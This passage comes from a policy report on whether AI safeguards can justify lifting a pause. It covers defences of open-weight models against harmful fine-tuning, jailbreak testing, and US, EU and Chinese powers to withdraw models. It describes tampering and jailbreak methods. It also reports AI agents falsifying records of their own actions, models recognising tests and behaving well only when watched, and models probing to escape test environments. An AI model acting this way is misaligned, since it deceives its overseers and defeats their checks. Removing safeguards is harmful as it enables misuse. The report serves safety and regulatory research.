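In the first term, which covers safety, Attack(θ) is the weights after a simulated attack, and H is a penalty that is high if the attacked model has become harmful. This penalty is averaged over all the kinds of attack used in training. In the second term, U is a penalty for losing ordinary ability. It rises if the model gets worse at predicting harmless text or if its internal processing of that text drifts from the original. λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the two terms. Setting λ₁ to zero would leave the model with no special protection, and setting λ₂ to zero would let the developer satisfy the formula by filling the weights with random noise, which would make the model safe but useless.

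How well the defense worked depended heavily on the choice of H. Tamirisa and colleagues first rewarded the model for making the attacker's error as large as possible. The model learned to produce a huge error at the start of an attack, but the attacker quickly recovered. They then rewarded the model for being as uncertain as possible about dangerous material, which impeded the attacker throughout.

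They tested the TAR model with up to 26 attacks, most of them 500 steps long (a step is one adjustment of the weights on a small batch of examples). After the attacks, the model averaged 35.2% on the biology questions, while models with earlier defences averaged between 61.3% and 66.0%. On chemistry and cybersecurity, its average stayed within four percentage points of the score expected from random guessing.

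TAR reduced the model's general knowledge, lowering scores on unrelated subjects by an average of 10.6 percentage points. That is a large loss for a developer to accept when its competitors add no such protection. TAR was also much better at suppressing knowledge than at preserving refusals. When Tamirisa and colleagues used it to protect refusals, jailbreaks still succeeded 63.9% of the time after tampering, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model. TAR withstood some kinds of retraining better than others, which suggests that its resistance was partly specific to the attacks used in its training.

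Later work found that several published defences, including some built specifically to resist tampering, failed against simple methods.

### Making harmful retraining ruin the model

Another approach is to assume that attackers will retrain the model, and to try to make the result worthless. In *Self-Destructing Models* (2022), Peter Henderson and colleagues proposed weights that anyone could adapt to harmless tasks but that would work badly when adapted to harmful ones. They tested their first algorithm on one narrow problem, stopping a language model from learning to extract demographic information about people.

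Wang and colleagues extended the idea to general language models with a method called SEAM. It relies on gradients. For any set of examples, the gradient is the direction of change in the weights that would increase the model's error fastest, and training moves the weights the opposite way. Let g₁ be the gradient for harmful examples and g₂ the gradient for ordinary ones. If an attacker takes a small training step of size η on harmful examples, the model's error on ordinary tasks changes by roughly:

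change in ordinary error ≈ −η × |g₁| × |g₂| × cos φ

Here |g₁| and |g₂| are the sizes of the gradients and φ is the angle between them. If the gradients point the same way, cos φ is 1, and training the model to be harmful also makes it better at ordinary work. If they are at right angles, cos φ is 0, and harmful training doesn't affect ordinary work. If they point in opposite directions, cos φ is −1, and harmful training makes the model worse at ordinary work.

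SEAM trains the model to bring cos φ as close to −1 as possible. It also trains the model to refuse harmful requests and increases its error on harmful answers, so that an attacker needs more training to get those answers and damages the model more in the process. Wang and colleagues report that a mild attack left the model mostly harmless and a strong one made it collapse. They also report that, without an attack, the model kept its ordinary abilities and users could still fine-tune it for legitimate tasks. SEAM's training is short, at 500 steps by default.

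These claims warrant caution because the formula holds only for small steps near the published weights, and the gradients may no longer oppose each other once an attacker has moved further away. Wang and colleagues also drew their attack examples from the collection of harmful questions they had used to build the defence. The examples were different, but a real attacker might use material from outside that collection that is quite unlike it.

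Ruining one copy of a model does not stop the attacker either, because the original file remains and the attacker can try again with other settings. Self-destruction therefore adds only the cost of the failed attempts to the cost of removing the safeguards. That could deter attackers if each attempt were expensive, but retraining a small model is cheap.

### Testing the defences side by side

Developers of these defences had mostly chosen their own attacks and measures, so their results were hard to compare. Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, tested 21 open-weight models in the same way. The models had up to 8 billion parameters, and five of them had extra defences. The nine kinds of tampering fell into three groups:

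- **Fine-tuning on harmless data** (two kinds), which imitates a user who weakens the safeguards by accident.
- **Fine-tuning on harmful data** (six kinds).
- **Interference with the model's internal representations** while it runs (one kind), which leaves the weights as they are.

Hossain and colleagues measured safety by giving each tampered model harmful requests and scoring its answers with an automatic grader, StrongREJECT. It scores each answer from 0 to 1 according to whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. They measured usefulness with MMLU-Pro, a general-knowledge test. They tried 40 settings for each pairing of model and attack, then kept the most harmful result among those where the model lost no more than 10% of its original MMLU-Pro score. A model that began at 45%, for example, had to score at least 40.5% after the attack.

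The limit on how much ability a model can lose prevents a misleading result. When the testers dropped the limit and looked only for the most harmful answers, some models became compliant but lost much of their competence. One model's MMLU-Pro score fell from 59% to 18%, so it would probably have been little help to a criminal.

None of the defences withstood every attack. With the limit in place, every model scored above 0.74 for harmfulness under at least one attack. The 7- and 8-billion-parameter models without extra defences reached 0.86 to 0.90.

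TAR did best among the five defended models. It lowered the worst score from 0.88 to about 0.76, but it reduced the model's general capability far more than Tamirisa and colleagues had reported. Before any attack, the released TAR model scored about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, compared with 0.45 for the undefended version. Some of that drop came from answers that were not in the requested format, but most came from wrong answers. Another defence, CRL, reduced the damage from fine-tuning on harmless data but gave almost no protection against deliberate attacks.

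Hossain and colleagues then made another 21 defended models themselves by applying seven defences to each of three base models. Four of the seven, including a self-destructing method called SDD, left average harmfulness within 0.04 of an undefended model on the two chat models tested. SEAM, a related method, was not among the seven, so SDD's result is only a warning about SEAM. Two other defences, CTRL and T-Vaccine, cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to between 0.07 and 0.09, nearly wiping out their general ability, yet attackers could still make those models harmful. A developer who used either defence would have lost most of the model's value for very little added safety.

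Some defences did work against a much weaker attack, limited to a short run with little harmful data. Hossain and colleagues tuned the settings of a defence called Booster, which then cut harmfulness on one model from 0.56 to 0.07. Such a defence could help a company that hosts fine-tuning and can limit what customers do, but it would not protect published weights.

Larger models were no harder to tamper with. Under the same kind of attack, Llama 3 70B scored 0.93 and the 8-billion-parameter version scored 0.83. These scores measure how willing and persuasive a tampered model is, not whether its instructions would work. TamperBench also covered only defences that rely on refusal, and the most promising results come from a different kind of defence.

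### Leaving the knowledge out

If developers filter dangerous material out of the training data, an attacker has to teach the model the missing science. O'Brien and colleagues at the research group EleutherAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and Oxford tested how much harder this makes the attack.

The researchers trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They trained one on the full dataset. For the others, they filtered out documents related to biological threats, first flagging any that contained at least two terms from a specialist list. The strictest version removed every flagged document, or 8.42% of documents in the main phase of training and 9.36% in a shorter final phase. In a milder version, a classifier reviewed the documents flagged in the final phase and cleared about half of them. Even with the classifier, filtering used less than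 1% of the computing needed for training.

It was hard to measure how little the filtered models knew, because anyone could score 46% on the standard biology test by always choosing the longest answer. O'Brien and colleagues threw out the questions that other models could guess from the options alone. They also made a second version in which the model rated each answer without seeing the alternatives, and the filtered models did no better than chance on that version.

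The filtered models then withstood up to 10,000 steps of adversarial fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. This was more than ten times what the best defences added after training could withstand. O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of ability in unrelated areas, including 53 academic subjects outside biology, reading comprehension and everyday physical reasoning. By this measure, filtering largely avoids TAR's severe trade-off between resistance and usefulness. It does have a drawback within biology, since the strict filter also removed many harmless scientific documents.

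Filtering also withstood accidental removal. When the researchers fine-tuned the models on ordinary encyclopedia text, the filtered ones gained no dangerous knowledge. The same fine-tuning quickly disabled circuit breaking, a rival defence that scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous topics.

However, a model that never learned a piece of information can still use it when given text that contains it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on biology papers, and the filtered models did well when given the abstract containing each answer. Adding circuit breaking prevented this in an untampered model, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning together with supplied text.

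How serious this is depends on what the attacker already has. O'Brien and colleagues note that someone who can find the right paper could read it without a model's help. But the hard part may be knowing which papers to look for and how to combine them. Casper and colleagues note that human experts search their own fields better than novices do, and that the same may be true of models. They know of no study comparing a large filtered model with an unfiltered one on complex tasks when both can search.

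The method has other limits:

- **It removes knowledge, not bad behaviour.** Earlier studies filtered out toxic text and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to jailbreak. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise scientific facts come from a small number of documents, while a tendency to be rude or compliant can arise from almost anything.
- **False facts did not help.** The researchers also tried training models on deliberately incorrect biology. This often improved the filtered models' scores, perhaps because it made them more familiar with the subject.
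- **Results vary with the filter.** Casper and colleagues cite a test in which filtering was ineffective on OpenAI's gpt-oss. Developers rarely publish enough detail to explain such differences.
- **Larger models may need more filtering.** A more capable model might learn a dangerous fact from fewer examples or infer it from harmless ones. O'Brien's models were weaker than other open models of their size, and far weaker than frontier models.

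Cybersecurity may be the hardest case for data filtering. Programmers need a model that understands software flaws more than virologists need a general chatbot's help. Finding a flaw to fix it also takes much the same knowledge as finding it to exploit it, an overlap that Casper and colleagues list as an open question for filtering. Filtering might therefore make an open model much safer in biology but leave it dangerous in cybersecurity, where OpenAI judged Astra to have reached the Critical level.

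### How expensive is 10,000 steps?

Steps are a convenient unit for researchers, but the removal-cost test compares costs. The two can look very different. O'Brien and colleagues' longest attack used about 305 million tokens, and the original training used 550 billion:

305 million ÷ 550 billion ≈ 0.0006

Training takes roughly as much computing per token in the attack as it did in the original training, so the attack used about 0.06% of the computing that went into the model. It took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, which would cost around $100 at an assumed rental price of $3 per chip per hour. The experiment shows that breaking the safeguard costs more than this, but not how much more, because the researchers stopped the attack at that point.

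They acknowledge that 10,000 steps "is not a very large amount" in absolute terms, and that anyone able to run 100 could run thousands more for very little extra. Casper and colleagues likewise say that attacks of several thousand steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

The attacker's main expense may be the training data. The biology, chemistry and cybersecurity material used in these tests cost more than $200,000 to produce, including the test questions. O'Brien and colleagues think that assembling good data for an attack might cost tens of thousands of dollars and require experts, and that dangerous material would be harder to obtain than their harmless substitute. If so, expertise accounts for most of the cost of removing safeguards, and computing for very little. That would stop many amateurs but not a well-funded group, and one such group could share the data or the finished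 model with everyone else.

Nobody yet knows how much an attack's success depends on the quality of its data. The answer matters more than whether safeguards withstand 10,000 or 20,000 training steps, because it determines whether an attacker mainly needs a hundred dollars or a team of biologists.

### What remains unsolved

Casper and colleagues' 2026 survey sets out 16 open technical problems in managing the risks of open-weight models. It finds that developers claim far more for defences added after training than others can confirm. Papers often report that a model resisted thousands or tens of thousands of examples of harmful fine-tuning, but outside teams that attack such models find they resist several hundred steps at most. Defences that last longer tend to damage the model's knowledge and fluency.

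One likely reason is that researchers train each defence against a narrow set of attacks. Attackers can also merge a model with another, remove parts of it, compress it, or distil its abilities into a new one. Casper and colleagues write that researchers have not yet tested the defences against attackers who use these methods. They also accept that any method applied after training may be fundamentally limited in what it can remove.

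Few developers report testing for the problem at all. Casper and colleagues examined the documentation of ten of the most downloaded language models released in 2025:

| Measure | Models whose documentation mentions it |
|---|---|
| Safety-related selection of training data | 6 of 10 |
| Tests of the model after deliberate tampering | 1 of 10 (gpt-oss) |
| Training designed to resist tampering | 0 of 10 |

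These counts cover only what developers report, and developers may do more. In 2025, Dombrowski and colleagues similarly found no sign in the public documents of Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek that the companies had tested their models with the safeguards removed. Thinking Machines was an exception in 2026, when it ran such tests on its Inkling models.

Weak incentives partly explain this. A developer who adds tamper resistance pays for the work and may end up with a model that performs worse, while the public gets most of the benefit. The research is also risky, since a defence that took a year to develop may fail as soon as others examine it. Rules that required developers to test models after tampering, or that made release depend on the results, would give them a reason to invest. Such rules would also show fairly quickly whether better defences are possible.

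One experiment could come close to settling the question. A developer would train two nearly identical models close to the frontier, one with the best available defences and one without. Several outside teams would receive the defended model's weights in a secure facility. Regulators would decide what share of the training cost an attack must exceed, and each team would have a budget equal to that share to cover data, skilled labour and computing. The teams could use any method, including combining attacks and supplying the model with documents. If no team could bring the defended model close to the undefended model's dangerous abilities, and the two did ordinary work about equally well, there would be good evidence that safeguards can survive publication against attacks within that budget. If even one team succeeded within the budget, the model should not be published, because attackers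 would need only one method that works.

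## What evidence would show that safeguards are sufficient

Outside teams could show that a model's safeguards withstand attacks up to a certain budget. Before lifting a pause, a regulator would also need to know who might attack the model, how much harm they could do and how the developer would respond if a safeguard failed. A developer could answer these questions in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes this as a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. Companies in aviation and nuclear power already write safety cases.

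### A safety case for a hosted model

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents a safety case for an imaginary company's hosted model. Without safeguards, the model could help people cause large-scale harm, for instance by developing a pathogen. The company claims that with safeguards, the model adds no more than a set amount of expected harm per year.

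Clymer and colleagues don't specify how much risk is acceptable. The EU's code of practice, as METR quotes it, asks developers to define measurable levels of risk but lets them choose the levels. To lift a pause, a regulator would have to set the limit itself, because a company could otherwise choose one it already met.

The example covers one kind of attacker, a novice who works alone, has less than $30,000 and spends more than two weeks on the attempt. Experts must first agree that the model could not add serious risk in any other way. The company then relies on six safeguards:

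- It trains the model to refuse dangerous requests.
- It checks customers' identities, so that people it bans can't easily return.
- It runs classifiers on both requests and answers.
- It bans repeat offenders and reports the worst cases to the police.
- It pays people who report jailbreaks, and buys them on black markets if they become cheap enough for a novice.
- It retrains the model and classifiers every 24 hours to block newly discovered jailbreaks.

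To test these safeguards, experts write a set of requests covering the help a novice would need. Testers who are skilled at evading safeguards and own no shares in the company try to get answers, and they earn large sums for succeeding. The company grades each answer from 0 (useless) to 1 (as helpful as the unprotected model's) and records how long the testers take. Whenever it would have banned a tester, it lets them keep their account but adds the time needed to get a new one, which a separate team has measured.

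The results show how much safeguards slow an attacker down. Suppose a novice needs 100 answers and makes five requests a day. With an unprotected model, this takes 20 days. If getting past the safeguards takes another 60 days, the novice needs 80 days for the same chance of success, and many would give up first. In simplified form, the company then estimates:

added harm per year = a × D × (p₁ − p₀)

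Here a is the number of attempts per year and D is the harm one success would cause. The average chance of success is p₁ with the protected model and p₀ without any model. Suppose there are 20 attempts a year and each success would kill 1,000 people. If p₀ is 0.1% and p₁ is 0.3%, the protected model adds 40 expected deaths a year. An unprotected model that raised the chance to 2% would add 380. A regulator with a limit of 50 added deaths a year would approve the protected model and reject the unprotected one.

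Those numbers are invented, and a real company would have to guess several of them. With 40 attempts a year instead of 20, the protected model would add 80 deaths and fail. Testing the safeguards can't show how many people will try to misuse a model. Clymer and colleagues call their formula a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and rely on experts to choose cautious values. A regulator should ask for the result under several plausible values, and be wary of a case that passes under only one.

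Part of the argument is also out of date. Clymer and colleagues assumed that the model could not cause large-scale harm by itself and that models could not fake good behaviour well enough to pass safety testing. A developer could not simply make these assumptions about Astra, which OpenAI places at its Critical level for cybersecurity.

### What a run of failed attacks proves

Suppose testers try to get past a safeguard and fail every time. If each attempt has the same chance p of succeeding and the attempts are independent, the chance that all n of them fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%:

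(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. After 300 failed attempts, the testers can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below about 1%. After 3,000, the bound falls to 0.1%.

Answering 0.1% of harmful requests is still a high failure rate for a service with millions of users. At that rate, 100,000 harmful requests would get about 100 answers, and one person making 1,000 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success.

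However, attempts are rarely independent. If testers produce 3,000 prompts by rewording ten basic ideas, and every version of an idea succeeds or fails together, they have effectively made only ten attempts. The upper bound is then about 26% rather than 0.1%.

Real attackers also learn from failure and share what works. Testers may measure a success rate near zero before anyone finds a universal jailbreak, a method that gets a model to answer almost any harmful request. Once someone posts one online, the success rate for people who use it could be close to 100%, although the model has not changed. The 3/n bound applies only to attempts like those the testers made, so it doesn't limit how often a new method could succeed.

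Testers can partly compensate by starting with an advantage. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, recommends telling them exactly how the safeguards work, or loosening the safeguards so the system is easier to attack. It also recommends separating the testers from the people who built the safeguards, so that the two groups don't share blind spots.

### Testing hosted safeguards by the hour

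The time an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak is a better measure of safeguards than the share of failed prompts, because experts adapt as attackers do. The UK AI Security Institute has tested frontier models since November 2023 and found universal jailbreaks in every system it examined, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. But for certain models and types of request, experts needed more and more time to find one. The government's announcement of the 2025 report, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, gives an example in which the time rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, a roughly 40-fold improvement.

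This is good evidence that developers can strengthen hosted safeguards, but weaker evidence that the safeguards are sufficient, since several hours is only about a day's work for a skilled person. A novice would probably take longer, and the developer might ban them or fix the flaw first. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* acknowledges that researchers can measure how hard it is to reach a dangerous ability, but need more research to relate that difficulty to overall risk.

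Developers' own test percentages are harder to use as evidence. In OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests in 2026, Astra refused 91.5% of requests. If a real attacker's attempts were independent and each had the same 8.5% chance of success, the attacker would have a 59% chance of getting past the refusals at least once in ten attempts. To interpret the refusal rate, a regulator would need to know how long the testers worked, how skilled they were and how many of the successful requests the other safeguards would have stopped.

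Bounties can supply evidence after release. If a developer offers a large reward for a universal jailbreak and experienced people spend months looking without success, that supports the claim that its safeguards are sufficient. A working jailbreak on sale for $500 would count heavily against that claim, because a novice with $30,000 could afford it.

Fast attacks are a problem for all of these safeguards. The imaginary company has a month to correct a dangerous weakness. That was soon enough in a simulation of the example, where risk took three months to exceed the limit after a universal jailbreak appeared. Clymer and colleagues accept that this approach would not work if an attacker could do serious harm in a few days or with a few requests, and they leave such threats as an open problem. Some cyberattacks are threats of this kind, so a safety case for a model like Astra has to rely much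 more on blocking the first dangerous request or stopping the task midway.

### Putting numbers on removal cost

The imaginary company's argument would fail for an open-weight model because it depends on nobody outside the company being able to remove the safeguards, and on the company being able to fix them within a month. A developer that wants to publish weights would have to show that removing the safeguards is expensive, as Harris's removal-cost test requires.

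The longest attack on the models with filtered training data used about 1/1,800 as much text as the original training. The next table shows how much longer the attack would have had to run to reach various shares of the original training. The costs assume the same chips at $3 per chip per hour.

| Share of original training | Tokens in the attack | Length compared with the actual test | Computing cost |
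|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% (the actual test) | 305 million | 1 | $100 |
| 1% | 5.5 billion | 18 times | $1,800 |
| 10% | 55 billion | 180 times | $18,000 |
| 50% | 275 billion | 900 times | $92,000 |
| 100% (parity) | 550 billion | 1,800 times | $184,000 |

If a regulator required that removing a safeguard take at least 10% as many tokens as training (55 billion), this result would demonstrate less than a hundredth of the required resistance. Running the attack for longer would not settle whether the safeguard meets that standard. O'Brien and colleagues had already gone through their biology documents twice, and to reach 55 billion tokens they would have had to go through them about 360 times or find much more material.

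Including the price of data makes the attack much more expensive relative to the cost of training a small model. O'Brien and colleagues guess that suitable documents would cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars. If they cost $50,000, the attack would cost about 27% of the $184,000 needed to train their model. For a frontier model that cost $200 million to train, the same share of computing would cost about $111,000. With the data, the attack would cost $161,000, or 0.08% of the training cost. The safeguard looks strong on the small model because data makes up most of the attack's cost, and the cost of data doesn't necessarily grow with the model. A regulator should therefore not assume that a ratio measured on a small model will hold at the frontier.

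All these figures come from an attack that failed, so they give only a lower bound on what that method would cost. A different method might succeed for much less. An attack that succeeds for $5,000 shows that removing the safeguards costs at most $5,000.

O'Brien and colleagues warn that other kinds of tampering would probably extract more dangerous information from their models, as fine-tuning combined with supplied papers already did. Someone who had those papers might therefore need much less effort than the longer test suggests.

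Regulators also need to agree on how to measure attacks. Casper and colleagues note that researchers use different measures, including tokens, steps, computing power and human effort, and that nobody yet knows which attacks a thorough test must include. Money is the most sensible common unit, provided it covers data and skilled labour as well as computing. The worst result should then determine whether the safeguards are sufficient. Hossain and colleagues also report an average across malicious attacks, which indicates how much searching an attacker might have to do, but later attackers can copy what the first one finds.

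### Retraining a model to be dangerous before release

A developer doesn't need tamper-resistant safeguards if its model would not be dangerous without them. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* uses the term "inability case" for the argument that a model can't cause a given harm. Evaluators can test a hosted model as it is, but for an open-weight model they have to test the most dangerous version someone else could make from it.

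OpenAI attempted a worst-case test before it released gpt-oss in 2025 by retraining the model for harmful purposes and evaluating the result.

Worst-case retraining tests measure how dangerous a model can become, while tamper-resistance tests measure how hard it is to make the model dangerous. A model could pass a worst-case retraining test even if its refusals could be removed in five minutes, as long as the retrained version still lacked dangerous abilities. This makes the test practical for today's less capable open models, but it can't be used to approve a model that is dangerous once retrained, however good its refusals are.

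The result also depends on how well the developer attacks its own model. A half-hearted attempt would produce a reassuring answer, which the developer has a commercial reason to want. In December 2025, METR found that only seven of twelve company policies included plans to draw out a model's full abilities during testing. Casper and colleagues note that a little fine-tuning, or letting a model reason repeatedly, can raise its abilities well above the advertised level. Outside teams should therefore be free to try these and other methods.

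### Evidence before training continues

Tests at release come too late to prevent accidents like the July attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes requiring developers to document safety in a structured way before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally the documents would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". The company doubts that developers can yet be as rigorous as the aviation or nuclear industries, because new and complex behaviour emerges as models become more capable.

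The guidelines include several things an inspector could check, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*:

- Developers should avoid rewarding models for cheating, and should check training tasks both by hand and with AI agents.
- They should track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and set levels at which this blocks further progress.
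- They should use partly trained versions of the model to look for ways out of its test environment.
- They should store records of agents' actions so that nobody can alter them later.
- Monitors should alert a person on call and automatically pause a run before it causes harm.

Records that cannot be altered address the July finding that some agents had falsified part of the record of their own actions. The check on whether models recognise tests matters for every other kind of evidence, because a model that behaves well only when it detects a test could pass every test. However, OpenAI's guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal use or release.

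OpenAI extended the idea in November with *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which describes three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model needs a safety review before moving to the next stage. OpenAI says it now trains frontier models without live internet access. Teams of its strongest models continually try to reach the internet, escape their security boundaries or contact agents they should be isolated from.

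Models that can adapt are a much harder test of safeguards than a fixed list of attacks. But a test environment that held against last month's best model may not hold against a more capable one, so the developer has to repeat the test as training progresses. OpenAI names its own Safety Advisory Group and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board as possible reviewers of its decisions. Before lifting a legally required pause, a regulator would also want someone without ties to the company to repeat the most important tests.

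### Who could test independently

The UK's AI Security Institute is the most obvious candidate to test safeguards on hosted models, given its record of finding jailbreaks. It also helps developers improve their safeguards, which is useful but makes it a less independent judge. Its researchers helped write both the example safety case and the study of filtered training data. A regulator could hire a different group to attack any defence the institute had helped design. University researchers, METR and commercial security companies could all take part, as long as their pay didn't depend on a developer's approval.

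Independent testers would need far more than an ordinary customer account:

| | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| What they attack | The full service, with an unprotected version for comparison | The weights themselves, in a secure facility |
| What they need to know | How each filter and monitor works | Which training data the developer removed, and how |
| What else they need | Accounts that stay open during testing, and months to work | Computing power, expert help and data up to the attacker's assumed budget |

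This access is risky because someone could steal the unprotected version of a hosted model, or leak a successful jailbreak before the developer had fixed it. Testing inside the developer's offices or a government facility would reduce the risk, as would publishing the hours spent and the number of failures but not the methods. Developers rarely publish details of their data filtering, but these should be easier to share.

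### When approval should lapse

Clymer and colleagues describe a safety case as an ongoing process, not a one-time certificate. Their imaginary company keeps paying testers after release and restricts access if it can't bring the risk back under the limit within a month. A regulator could make the same condition binding, and end approval for a hosted model in any of these situations:

- Someone finds a serious jailbreak and the developer doesn't fix it in the time allowed.
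- The developer makes the model more capable, connects it to new tools or weakens a safeguard.
- New evidence shows that attackers are more numerous or more skilled than the safety case assumed.
- A fixed period passes without a new round of tests.

The length of that period should depend on how quickly the threat changes. The UK AI Security Institute reported in 2025 that AI performance was doubling every eight months in some areas, and attackers can use newer models to look for weaknesses in older ones. METR found that nine of the twelve company policies specified when or how often to evaluate models. But repeating a test does little good unless the company must restrict a model that fails.

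An expiry date on the approval of an open-weight model wouldn't help, because existing copies would keep working. The safeguards must therefore be strong enough at release to withstand several years of improving attacks. If the cost of removing a safeguard halved every year and training costs stayed the same, removal would need to cost eight times the required amount at release for the safeguard to remain adequate for three years.

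A developer could keep the ability to withdraw a model for longer by publishing most of it and running the remaining layers on its own servers. Casper and colleagues call this split deployment. Users could study and adapt the published part, while the developer could watch for misuse and still switch the whole model off. However, communication between the two parts slows the model, and researchers don't yet know how easily an attacker could reconstruct the missing layers.

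## Whether a government can enforce a pause within its borders

A regulator that finds a model's safeguards inadequate needs the legal power to keep the model off the market. The nearest thing to an enforced pause so far came on 12 June 2026, when the US government made Anthropic switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Anthropic had released Fable to the public on 9 June with strong safeguards, and had given Mythos, which has fewer, to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive security work.

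### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic received the order on 12 June, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The Commerce Department told the company to deny both models to every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled the models for everyone. A company that already checked its customers' nationality could have kept serving Americans, and the same order would have looked much less like a pause.

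Commerce acted after learning that Amazon researchers had got past Fable's safeguards. They had prompted the model to find software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, compared the result to a working cyber weapon and said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* describes a workaround that gave access to Mythos's full cyber abilities.

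Anthropic disputed this. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company tested eight other models, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, and that all of them could produce the same exploit demonstration. If that is right, the jailbreak added almost no risk. But Anthropic ran those tests itself and had a lot of revenue at stake, and the government has not published evidence that would let outsiders judge between the two accounts.

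On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos again. It lifted the controls completely on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, although it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The company promised government testers earlier access to future models and their safeguards, prompt reports of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. Commerce kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

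The episode shows that the US government can stop a hosted model in an evening, and that such an order can be arbitrary. The Commerce Department gave no specific reason in its letter, held no hearing before the order and had published no standard for Fable to meet, so Anthropic had to negotiate what would count as a fix. The company objected that if one narrow jailbreak justified a recall, nobody could release a frontier model. The objection is fair, because the UK AI Security Institute has a record of finding universal jailbreaks, which are far more serious.

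The government also treated companies differently. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that officials asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, but Rozenshtein found no reported plans for similar export controls on other models with comparable cyber abilities. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whose department was already in a court fight with Anthropic, publicly celebrated the order. Even if officials acted only on security grounds, Anthropic had reason to suspect a grudge.

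### Whether the order was lawful

Commerce relied on the Export Administration Regulations, which control what American companies may send abroad. It sent an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the regulation Commerce cited, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, concerns military intelligence users in certain countries, such as Russia and China. But the order covered foreigners from every country. Commerce also cited a statute, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

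A more basic problem is that using a hosted model may not be an export. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's country, but only if the company "releases" the technology. A Fable user sends a prompt and gets an answer, but never sees the weights. Commerce has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and it said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release. Commerce could argue that foreign laboratories can distil a model from its answers, but it does not count showing a foreigner a program's compiled version as an export, even though someone can reconstruct the source code from it.

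In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Loveless makes the government's case that export controls have always covered intangible technology and software, and that they exist to govern things like a frontier model with both civilian and military uses. Rozenshtein considers the authority plausible but doubts that it covers all remote use. He notes that in January the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreign access over the internet. Legislators would have had little reason to pass the bill if existing law already covered such access.

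The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, and Commerce lifted the controls a week later. Anthropic disagreed with the order but obeyed it, so the episode is better evidence of how companies respond to such a letter than of what a court would allow.

### Powers in Europe and China

The European Union has a much clearer power to withdraw a model. Article 93 of its AI Act lets the European Commission require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict its availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The Commission can first demand documents under Article 91 and evaluate the model under Article 92. It can also open a "structured dialogue" with the provider and make any commitments the provider offers binding. If the provider disobeys, Article 101 allows a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

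These powers took effect on 2 August 2026 and were still largely untested in early December. A European regulator had acted quickly under another law in 2023, when Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks while it added privacy notices and age checks.

The AI Act does not require approval before release, but it does give the Commission early warning. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will pass the threshold for the strictest duties, normally 10²⁵ training operations. The act largely does not regulate research and testing before a model reaches the market, so it offers little protection against an accident like the July attack on Hugging Face.

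Since August 2023, China has required companies to complete a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion or mobilise people. Regulators can decline to complete the filing, so in practice the system works much like approval. Under a national standard, companies should prepare at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, including subversion, discrimination and breaches of privacy.

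More than 300 services had completed China's pre-launch checks by the end of March 2025, which suggests that a government can run such checks on a large scale. But the tests deal mostly with the content of a model's answers, and a model could pass them and still be very good at hacking. The rules also apply to services for the public in mainland China and exclude internal use. It is unclear how far they cover a developer that only posts weights for download.

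### What American states can do

None of the three main state laws requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model.

| State law | What it mainly requires | Power to block a release |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | A published safety framework, a report with each new frontier model, and incident reports | None |
| New York, RAISE Act | Similar disclosure and incident reports, from 1 January 2027 | None after amendment |
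| Illinois, SB 315 | Risk transparency and outside audits | None apparent |

New York's legislature originally voted to forbid the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version of the bill dropped that ban. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill with a similar ban, in 2024.

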